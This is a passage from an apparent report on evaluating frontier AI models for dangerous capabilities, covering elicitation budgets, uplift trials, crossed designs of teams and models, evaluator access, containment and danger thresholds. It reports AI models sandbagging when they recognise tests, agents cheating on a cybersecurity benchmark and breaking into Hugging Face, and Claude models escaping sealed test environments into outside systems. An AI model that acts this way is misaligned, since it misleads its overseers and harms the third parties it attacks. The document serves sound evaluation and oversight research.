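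METR (2026) draws a similar distinction for spending. If the score barely changes with spending, evaluators can report the score at some reasonable level of spending. If more spending brings large gains, they need a measure that accounts for those gains.

A flat curve is evidence only about the methods that the team tried. DeepSeek-V3 improved significantly with a new scaffold, and a team couldn't have predicted that from a curve for the old one. A rising curve can also mislead if it plots the best development score so far. For the ten equally good prompts in the earlier example, that curve would climb from 40% to 51% through luck alone.

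Evaluators may run out of time while elicitation is still improving performance. In 2024, METR had only about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. Neither model outperformed the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

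In 2026, the same difficulty arose with tokens instead of working days. AISI found that the latest models scored higher on its cyber tasks with more than 100 million tokens per task than with 50 million. It also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on that test and made progress that earlier models could not.

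AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as the budget grows. It is also developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Until such forecasts prove reliable, an evaluator who stops while performance is still rising can report what the model achieved but not what it would achieve with a larger budget.

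### Trials with human participants

Some dangerous-capability evaluations measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people do a harmful task or a safe substitute for one. Each participant decides what to ask, which answers to trust and when to give up, so in effect each does their own elicitation.

Organisers can't prescribe these conversations without losing what they want to measure, but they can assign people to models at random, so that only chance would give one model more of the skilled users. With enough people, the difference between the group averages then estimates the difference between the models for users like these. But if each person uses only one model, the trial can't show which people would have done better with the other. In a crossed design, everyone uses both models, but people carry what they learn in the first session into the second.

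*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The score from the AI-only condition helps show whether participants contributed much themselves or mostly passed on the system's answers. It can also show that participants got less out of the model than it was capable of, although a language model can't do physical laboratory work by itself.

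They also recommend that organisers specify in advance the factors most likely to increase uplift and vary them where possible. These include participants' training with the model, the tools around it, the computing budget, fine-tuning, and the chance to learn through repeated use. For example, organisers can measure how much of the uplift depends on users' skill by training half the participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers should define the population by its expertise in the subject and familiarity with AI, because effects vary substantially with both. A result for novices who rarely use AI may not hold for novices who use it every day.

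The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how often people succeed without help. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase in performance. A February 2026 trial of biology novices had 153 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size would have about a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%. A rise from 2% to 10% is also fivefold, but detecting it as reliably would take about 450 people.

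Their main measure, performance with AI divided by performance without it, is unstable when success is rare. If 2% of people succeed without AI, a group of 77 has about a one-in-five chance of producing no successes. The ratio would then be infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability. Organisers can avoid a false alarm by also reporting both success rates with their uncertainty.

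As with interactions between models and protocols, the lack of a statistically significant effect doesn't prove there is none. For any claim of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. Even a convincing result describes only the average participant. A few people who get much more out of the model could matter more, so the organisers should also examine the most successful conversations.

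### Models that react to the test

So far, we have treated the model as passive, with abilities that the evaluator draws out more or less successfully. But a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The result is then no longer the sum of a model effect and an evaluator effect.

Suppose models A and B are equally capable, but B holds back when it recognises a test. Only team 1's prompts make the test obvious. Model A scores 50% with team 1 and 60% with team 2, while B scores 20% and 60%. Switching from team 1 to team 2 adds 10 points for A and 40 for B, so no single estimate of the team effect fits both models.

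An unexpectedly large interaction of this kind could alert evaluators to the problem. But if B recognises both teams' tests, it will score low with both, and the statistical analysis will count the low scores as a model effect. Adding more teams with similar methods would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they could affect the results. A model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test, and researchers can't yet reliably measure unspoken awareness.

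Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know. In its guidelines, METR suggests using a password-locked model, which researchers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation works, the model should score as well without the password as with it. METR didn't make this check a firm requirement. In its 2025 reports on DeepSeek-V3 and on the later DeepSeek and Qwen models, it warned that its evaluations were not robust to sandbagging.

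*The Elicitation Game* compares several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a new type designed to be more resistant. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the more resistant models. The study recommends fine-tuning where possible, and its results suggest that combining methods helps.

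An evaluation plan can therefore reserve time for fine-tuning and specify what would trigger it, such as the model remarking that it is being tested or scoring unexpectedly low on easy tasks. Many outside evaluators would need the developer to give them fine-tuning access. Researchers trained these test models to hide their abilities, so success with them is only indirect evidence that fine-tuning would work on a model that had learned to hold back by itself.

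## How should an evaluation with several models and teams be commissioned?

Whoever commissions the evaluation needs to have at least two teams test the same models on the same tasks, with the same access and time. Currently, developers commission many outside tests, often for one of their own models at a time, and tend to give each evaluator a different subject. The results rarely overlap enough to show how much of a score came from the evaluator.

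### Access before release

The developer usually chooses its outside evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it worked with the US and UK government institutes and with outside laboratories including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave o3's evaluators early versions of the model as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams "apply their own methods".

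*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports of such evaluations. Evaluators often get only black-box access, so they can send prompts and read replies but can't examine or change the model's internals. The paper sorts evaluation periods into categories from no access before release to more than 20 business days, though no developer appears to have given anyone more than 20. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A team with three weeks or less usually has no time to build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests, so a low score may partly reflect the deadline.

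Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, a version without safety training, filters that evaluators can switch off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control of sampling, and the probability the model gives each possible next token | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
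| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal activity | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Large jumps, when the release decision depends on the result |

A team's access to a model affects how much of the model's ability it can bring out. A team with AL2 can fine-tune the model on its own data, while a team with AL1 has to use the versions the developer supplies. If teams with different access levels test the same model, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both skill and access. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could offer AL2 now. They add that the token probabilities that come with it would let evaluators get equally precise results from fewer runs, which would help a team with little time.

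### Rules and pledges

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Depending on the risk and the method, evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results. They may need this information to elicit the model properly, which the Code also requires. After release, outside evaluators should be able to study the version with the fewest safeguards. These duties depend heavily on what "appropriate" means, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their reading is open to dispute. None of the duties they describe requires a second team to repeat the first team's tests.

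Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company has complied, or when it needs to investigate an EU-wide risk. In principle, it could appoint the same experts to evaluate several companies' models, so that the results would be comparable.

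Government institutes work mainly through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies have since given the US and UK institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the companies, and can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary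 White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The two companies have since carried out their promises differently. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

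Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December and can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. OpenAI approves each person, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

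More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter calling for stronger terms. They want evaluators to have the access of a highly privileged employee, protection from retaliation and control over their own reports. They also want each developer to embed several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. This last condition comes closest to what a crossed design needs, but a developer could meet it by hiring one organisation for hacking and another for biology. Their conclusions could then differ even though neither organisation had tested the other's.

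### One evaluator for each hazard

Suppose a developer commissions outside tests of two successive models:

| | Hacking | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Team 1, one week | Team 2, one week | Team 3, one week |
| Model B | Team 4, one week | Team 2, one week | Team 3, four weeks |

If model B scores higher at hacking, the reason may be that team 4 is better at elicitation than team 1. If it scores higher on autonomy, the three extra weeks may be responsible. Only the biology results allow a fair comparison, and even those show only how the models perform when team 2 tests them. Readers also can't conclude that either model is more dangerous in one field than another, because the teams and tasks differ between fields.

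OpenAI's four embedded assessors also have separate assignments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. These are studies of behaviour and safeguards, not dangerous capabilities. Dividing the work this way covers more topics, but if one assessor misses something, the other three probably won't be looking for it.

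For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a single team assessed internal models from several developers. Each company gave METR access to its most capable model, including the model's private reasoning, and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Using one team keeps differences between evaluators out of the comparison, but measuring how much METR itself affected the results would require a second team.

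Developers have also tested each other's models. In an exchange reported by VentureBeat, OpenAI and Anthropic examined how each other's models behaved in simulated high-stakes situations. Anthropic said afterwards that no research team "can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". A similar exchange for dangerous capabilities would form a small crossed design if each company also ran the same tests on its own models. But both teams would have a commercial interest in the outcome, so a government institute, a regulator or a jointly funded body would be a better organiser.

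### Twelve pairings instead of sixteen

Four teams that each test four models have 16 pairings to run. If each team leaves out a different model, 12 are enough. This table shows when each team tests each model:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | First | Third | Second | – |
| Model B | Third | First | – | Second |
| Model C | Second | – | Third | First |
| Model D | – | Second | First | Third |

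Three teams test each model, and every pair of models shares two teams (models A and B share teams 1 and 2). If one team drops out, every pair still has at least one team in common. Each model is also tested first, second and third once, so no model gains an advantage from teams improving with practice. The organiser draws lots to assign the real teams and models to places in the design.

The next table shows how much precision this gains or loses. It uses the variance components from the earlier worked example, 56 for teams and 12 for the remainder, and treats the teams as a sample from a wider population. Standard errors are in percentage points.

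| Design | Pairings | Standard error of the gap between two models | Standard error of one model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, each with its own model | 4 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| One team tests all four models | 4 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Three teams test all four models | 12 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Four teams each test three models | 12 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Four teams test all four models | 16 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Giving each model its own team is the worst way to use four pairings if the aim is to compare models. Of the two designs with 12 pairings, the one with three teams is slightly better for ranking models, and the one with four teams is better for estimating each model's level of capability. Four teams also try a wider range of elicitation methods, which matters if the organiser wants to know the most a model can do.

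The incomplete design relies more on the assumption that team and model effects add up. If team 4 would have found an unusually good way to elicit model A, nobody will discover it. The 12 scores are also used to estimate seven quantities (the overall level, three differences between models and three between teams), which leaves little data for estimating the remainder.

The previous section's invented budget is two engineers for five working days and $10,000 of computing per pairing. At that rate, the incomplete design takes 120 engineer-days and costs $120,000 in computing, while the full design takes 160 engineer-days and costs $160,000. Each team needs 15 working days for three models, so it could finish within the EU Code's 20 business days with a week left to set up and check its software. With four models, elicitation alone would fill the 20 days.

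### Linking separate groups with an anchor model

Sometimes two evaluations already exist, or secrecy rules limit which teams can see which models. Suppose teams 1 and 2 test models A and B, while teams 3 and 4 test models C and D. The two groups share no model or team, so their results aren't connected. An anchor model, which every team tests, can link them. Model A becomes the anchor if teams 3 and 4 also test it. The scores in this example are invented.

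| | Average from teams 1 and 2 | Average from teams 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (anchor) | 40% | 52% |
| Model B | 50% | – |
| Model C | – | 45% |
| Model D | – | 55% |

Before the anchor results arrive, model D appears to be the best, 5 points ahead of B. But teams 3 and 4 score the anchor 12 points higher than teams 1 and 2 do. If the same shift applies to every model, teams 1 and 2 would have given D about 43% and C about 33%. B would then lead D by 7 points, and C would be the weakest of the four.

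This link requires two extra pairings. With the same variance components as before, the estimated gap between two models that share two teams has a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error is 4.9 points for B and C, which the analyst can compare only through the anchor, because the errors of two comparisons accumulate. If only team 3 tested the anchor, the organiser would need one fewer pairing, but the standard error for B and C would rise to 5.7 points.

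The adjustment depends on the anchor responding to each team's methods as the other models do. This fails if, for example, teams 3 and 4 have tuned their scaffolds for model A. The anchor should therefore be a model that no team knows especially well, or that all know equally well. It should also solve a moderate share of the tasks, since teams' scores can differ little on a model that scores near 0% or 100%. With two anchors from different developers, the organiser can check whether the shift is about the same for both. An open model is a convenient anchor because a company can't withdraw it, so the organiser can use it to connect this year's results to next year's.

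A shared team can provide the link instead. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it ran the same capability tests at both companies, its results could connect those of evaluators who work with only one company, as long as those evaluators ran the same tests too.

### A contract in two parts

Even a complete grid doesn't show why one team scores higher than another. A two-part contract could help. This is an inference from the designs and cases above, and no evaluator is known to have used such a contract.

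In the first part, every team runs a common protocol, with the same software, prompts and token budget. Differences between teams then come mostly from execution, such as a misconfigured machine or a mistake in running the model, and from chance. In the second part, each team elicits as much as it can with its own methods. The change from the first part to the second shows what its elicitation added. In this invented example, three teams each test two models:

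| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, common protocol | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| Model A, free elicitation | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| Gain for model A (points) | 7 | 17 | 12 |
| Model B, common protocol | 40% | 39% | 32% |
| Model B, free elicitation | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| Gain for model B (points) | 6 | 11 | 13 |

Team 3's methods raised scores about twice as much as team 1's, but someone who saw only the final results would probably call team 3 the weakest at elicitation, because it has the lowest score in every row of percentages. It was already 7 or 8 points behind with the common protocol, which points to a fault in how it ran the tests. Team 2's methods helped model A more than model B and cut B's lead from 8 points to 2. The other two teams' methods left that lead almost unchanged.

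The organiser should compare the common results before the second part begins. It can tell team 3 that its scores look low without revealing anything about the other teams' methods. Team 3 then looks for the fault, fixes it and repeats the common protocol. In 2024, the government institutes closed most of their gap on mathematics questions in a similar way, though they compared their code directly.

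The separation isn't perfect. In the second part, new software can introduce faults that would look like weak elicitation. Teams may also borrow ideas from the common protocol, so the organiser should keep it simple and avoid presenting it as a recommended approach.

Once all the results are in, the organiser can run each team's finished scaffold on every model, using the same machines. If model A still scores about 48% with team 2's scaffold, the team's advantage lies in the software. If the score falls to 38%, the advantage probably came from something the team did by hand or from luck. This step needs computing but little extra engineering. It can also fill the gaps in an incomplete design, though if nobody has tuned a scaffold for a model, the score may underestimate what the team could have achieved with that model.

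### Terms that keep the teams comparable

The contract has to prevent differences between teams that have nothing to do with execution or elicitation.

| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every team gets the same model versions, safeguards, fine-tuning rights and help from developers | Differences in access that look like differences in skill |
| Every pairing gets the same engineering hours and computing budget | Extra work on one model or by one team |
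| The organiser balances the order of the models and assigns places by lot | Practice that favours the models a team tests last |
| Teams don't share methods or scores until all have submitted their results | Copied ideas that make the teams look more alike than they are |
| One group scores all the transcripts, without knowing which team produced them | Lenient or strict scoring that looks like a team effect |
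| The organiser receives complete logs, including failed and abandoned runs | Undetected cheating, faults and selective reporting |
| All parties agree on publication before testing starts | Missing results that depend on what the results were |

Equal access may be the hardest term to secure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If a developer's engineers explain the model's quirks to one team and not to another, giving both teams equal hours won't make their elicitation equal. The organiser could collect questions from all the teams and send every team the answers.

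Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, a contract would remove some of the doubt by specifying which employees may talk to evaluators and protecting them when they do.

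When several developers take part and each has the right to approve staff, they all have to do so before the organiser assigns models to teams. The statistical analysis treats "team 2" as the same team for every model. If one developer rejects team 2's best engineer, the team will be weaker on that developer's models, and the loss will appear in the analysis as an interaction between model and team.

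Publication terms can also bias the results, because a developer that can block a result after seeing it is more likely to block an unflattering one. A redaction right limited to security and trade secrets would let developers hide an attack method but not a score. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants redactions to be limited in time. OpenAI wants companies to have time to fix what assessors find before it becomes public, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay wouldn't distort the comparison if it had a fixed length and applied to every developer. If a dispute still keeps a result from being published, the organiser can at least disclose that it is missing. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

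### Cost, expertise, secrecy and timing

The organiser can often pay for a second team by running fewer tasks, since extra tasks can't average out how well a scaffold suits a particular model. Hardy and colleagues project that a better allocation of tests could cut the cost of ranking models by up to 83%. That figure comes from spreading tests across varied general benchmarks, so the saving for a single hazard could be much smaller.

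Funding also affects a team's independence. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter oppose such business ties. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid the conflict, but few could pay for a large crossed evaluation. If developers paid into a common fund and the organiser chose the teams, no team would depend on the company whose model it was testing.

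A shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators of that attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Incomplete designs reduce each team's work, and government institutes and commercial security firms can add to the supply of evaluators. Two good teams that both test the same two models also provide more information than four teams with no models in common. A weak second team can expose errors in how the tests were run without getting close to the most the model can do, so the organiser shouldn't treat that team's low scores as reassuring.

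Developers may object that a team testing several companies' models could pass one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues take this risk seriously but think companies can manage it with methods other industries commonly use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and supervised rooms for sensitive documents. Teams can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Most of the design above needs equal access rather than deep access, and AL1 would be enough at first.

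The tests may be sensitive, because a detailed plan for a biology evaluation could help someone build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies measure how much their models help people do harm in incompatible ways, so the results are hard to compare. They propose that government institutes keep evaluation plans in a secure register and have independent experts review the methods before data collection. An organiser could keep its common protocol in such a register and publish the grid of scores without the tasks.

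A release schedule may leave no time for 12 pairings, and the model may change during testing. But usually only one of the models is new, so the teams can test the others in advance and save the weeks before release for the new one. The teams will then have had the most practice when they test the new model, so each should rerun an anchor at the end to measure how much the team has improved. METR designed its risk report to be repeated periodically, independently of any release. Developers could plan for a crossed evaluation scheduled the same way, although a dangerous new model might come out between rounds.

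### Containment

In summer 2026, several tests of hacking ability caused real attacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Free elicitation increases this risk because its purpose is to get a model's best performance, often with the safeguards off. If four teams each build their own test environment, any of the four could have a flaw that lets a model out.

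The organiser could instead provide one sealed environment and have every team run its agents there. A single flaw would then affect every test. ITPro has reported that Irregular, an outside testing firm, was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside specialists should therefore try to break out of the environment before any team runs a model in it. During the tests, someone who doesn't work for any of the teams should watch the network traffic and have the authority to stop a run.

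The two-part contract also lets the organiser check containment under milder conditions first, because the common protocol uses simple, familiar software. If an agent escapes during that part, free elicitation shouldn't begin. Even if none escapes, free elicitation may still be unsafe, because an agent with a better scaffold may find an exit that it missed with the simple one. For the most capable models, the organiser may have to limit the tools teams can use or leave out some tasks. Those limits should apply to every model and be reported beside the scores, since they reduce the maximum capability that the evaluation can show.

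## How should a score that varies between teams be compared with a danger threshold?

A danger threshold is a fixed level, so an evaluator needs to know a model's score as well as its rank. In the earlier grid of three models and four teams, every team ranked C first, B second and A third. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks. Based on the scores from team 1 or team 2, no model would need them. Model C would need them based on team 3's scores, and both B and C would based on team 4's. The team effect therefore changes how many models need safeguards, even though it doesn't change the ranking.

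Model B is the hardest to judge because its scores of 28%, 40%, 40% and 52% average 10 points below the threshold, but the best is 2 points above it.

### The average or the best team?

Thresholds often specify who the model would be helping. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, create known threats. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly distinguishes people with basic technical backgrounds from a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

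The average score across teams is a better guide than the best team's score when the danger is that many people of ordinary skill could each do more harm, because a regulator then needs to know how the model performs for most of them. Professional evaluators probably get more out of a model than novices would, so their average may already overstate what novices could do. But this argument fails if skill is easy to copy. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, a novice can download it and may get results close to the best team's.

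The best team's score is appropriate when the concern is the most capable attacker, who can hire talent, try many methods and keep the one that works. OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could elicit. It tests with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it would add fine-tuning if it planned to release the weights. An average across teams can fall for reasons that don't matter to such an attacker. If the organiser hired a fifth team that scored only 20% with model B, the average would drop from 40% to 36%, even though the model could still do everything it did for team 4.

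Even the average doesn't clearly put model B below the threshold. If the four teams are a sample of competent teams, the average has a standard error of 4.1 points. Four teams also give only a rough estimate of how much teams vary, and allowing for that widens the 95% interval to about 28% to 52%. Under METR's example protocol, a model counts as above the threshold if its interval includes the threshold. More runs by the same four teams would barely narrow this interval, but with eight teams and the same spread, it would be about 33% to 47%, and B would count as below the threshold.

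### Why the highest score rises with the number of teams

Adding teams makes the average more precise, but it pushes the highest score up. If team scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. The same effect inflates one team's score when it picks the best of several prompts. With the worked example's standard deviation of 8.2 points between different teams' results, a model that averages 40% would give:

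| Number of teams | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 55% |

Using ten teams instead of four would therefore raise the expected highest score above the threshold without any change to the model. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could choose to hire only one or two teams.

Some of the rise is real, because ten teams try more methods than four and an attacker might also find the best one. If 9 of the 12 points of remainder variance are run-to-run error, as in the earlier example, luck accounts for less than 2 of the 13 points by which the best of ten teams beats the average. Lenient scoring and undetected cheating are harder to discount, because they are part of the team component.

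A difference of a few points may put a score on either side of a threshold. Team 4 scored 52% with model B, but the model and team averages predict 49%. Team 4's usual score for B is just below the threshold if the extra 3 points came from a lucky run, and just above it if they came from a scaffold that suits B.

### Repeating the result or choosing a percentile

One remedy is for the best team to repeat its test on new tasks without changing its scaffold. The new tasks serve the same purpose as tasks held out during tuning. Someone outside the team should first read the transcripts of the successes. METR also suggests checking that the model does better on easier tasks and that a few tasks don't dominate the score.

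If a score is close to the threshold, the organiser needs to repeat the evaluation with many more attempts. One run on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to distinguish 49% from 52%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 attempts. If the organiser gets them by running the same 200 tasks twelve times, the result applies only to those tasks.

The developer can strengthen its safeguards while the checks continue. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking, and said this had made work on monitoring and containment more urgent. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Acting early matters because a false alarm at this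 level could halt development unnecessarily. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to stop further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Another remedy is to estimate a stated upper percentile of teams, such as the score that only one competent team in ten would beat. Unlike the maximum, this quantity doesn't rise as the organiser hires more teams. Leaving out run-to-run error, the standard deviation between teams testing one model is √(56 + 3), or 7.7 points:

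90th percentile = 40 + 1.28 × 7.7 = 49.8%

95th percentile = 40 + 1.64 × 7.7 = 52.6%

The organiser has to choose the percentile before seeing the scores, because that choice determines whether model B crosses the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain. Even if B's true average were exactly 40%, the 90th percentile could be anywhere from about 46% to 77% with four teams, and from about 47% to 58% with ten. The estimate also depends on scores following a normal distribution in the upper tail, where there is least data, and on the hired teams resembling the attackers. A percentile estimated from commercial security firms' scores may be a poor guide to what a state's best hackers could achieve.

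With only a few teams, repeating the best result is more practical than using a percentile. A percentile becomes useful when the organiser can pool data from many evaluations.

### Safety margins for untried elicitation

Even a confirmed best score covers only the methods that somebody tried. A safety margin allows for better ones. METR suggests a margin that covers improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation and improvements by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. Evaluators add the expected gain from these improvements to the score, then compare the total with the threshold.

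The size of the margin added to a score can determine whether it reaches the threshold. Model A's best score was 36%. Adding the 8 points that METR gained from extra work on its GPT-4 agent would bring A to 44%, while adding 16 points, the top of METR's range, would bring it to 52%. Even 16 points may be too little for newer models on hacking tasks.

Another rough guide to the size of the margin is the gap between the best and second-best teams' scores on each model. The gap is 0 points for model A, 12 for B and 6 for C. Without team 4, the other three teams would have reported a highest score of 40% for B and would have needed a 12-point margin to cover what one more team could do. These gaps can't reflect techniques that nobody has invented yet.

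Setting a threshold deliberately low also provides a margin. In 2024, METR proposed that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. METR now calculates horizons differently, but it estimates 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, so leading models have almost certainly passed the one-hour threshold.

### How developers set their margins

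Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for a model to grow before the next evaluation, but Anthropic later dropped this number. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) records that its tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment without stronger safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The July 2026 version recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic had already concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below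 a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts the margin into "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger before it can reach a critical level between assessments. The company can adjust these thresholds if rapid progress makes the safety buffer too small. It can also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This avoids needless alarms but lets the company relax a warning that its own model has triggered. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the policy, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

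OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but an internal group then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a size. It also says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. By that standard, model B would count as over the threshold whether the regulator used the average score or the best team's score. The rules may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is revising its Preparedness Framework.

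A margin described in words lets a company respond to unexpected evidence, but outsiders can't check whether the company used the same margin for a model it was eager to release as for one it wasn't.

### Does elicitation give an upper or a lower bound?

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on what a model will do in a particular setting. The two positions are compatible if the upper bound applies only to specified attackers with specified access for a limited time.

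Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the evaluation team as a stand-in for the attackers. If the model and its surroundings stay fixed, the team's results bound what the attackers could elicit, as long as the team is at least as capable as they are. Evaluators can judge this by comparing labour and skill. In the paper's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely combined pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The team can also read any new elicitation research that the terrorists can.

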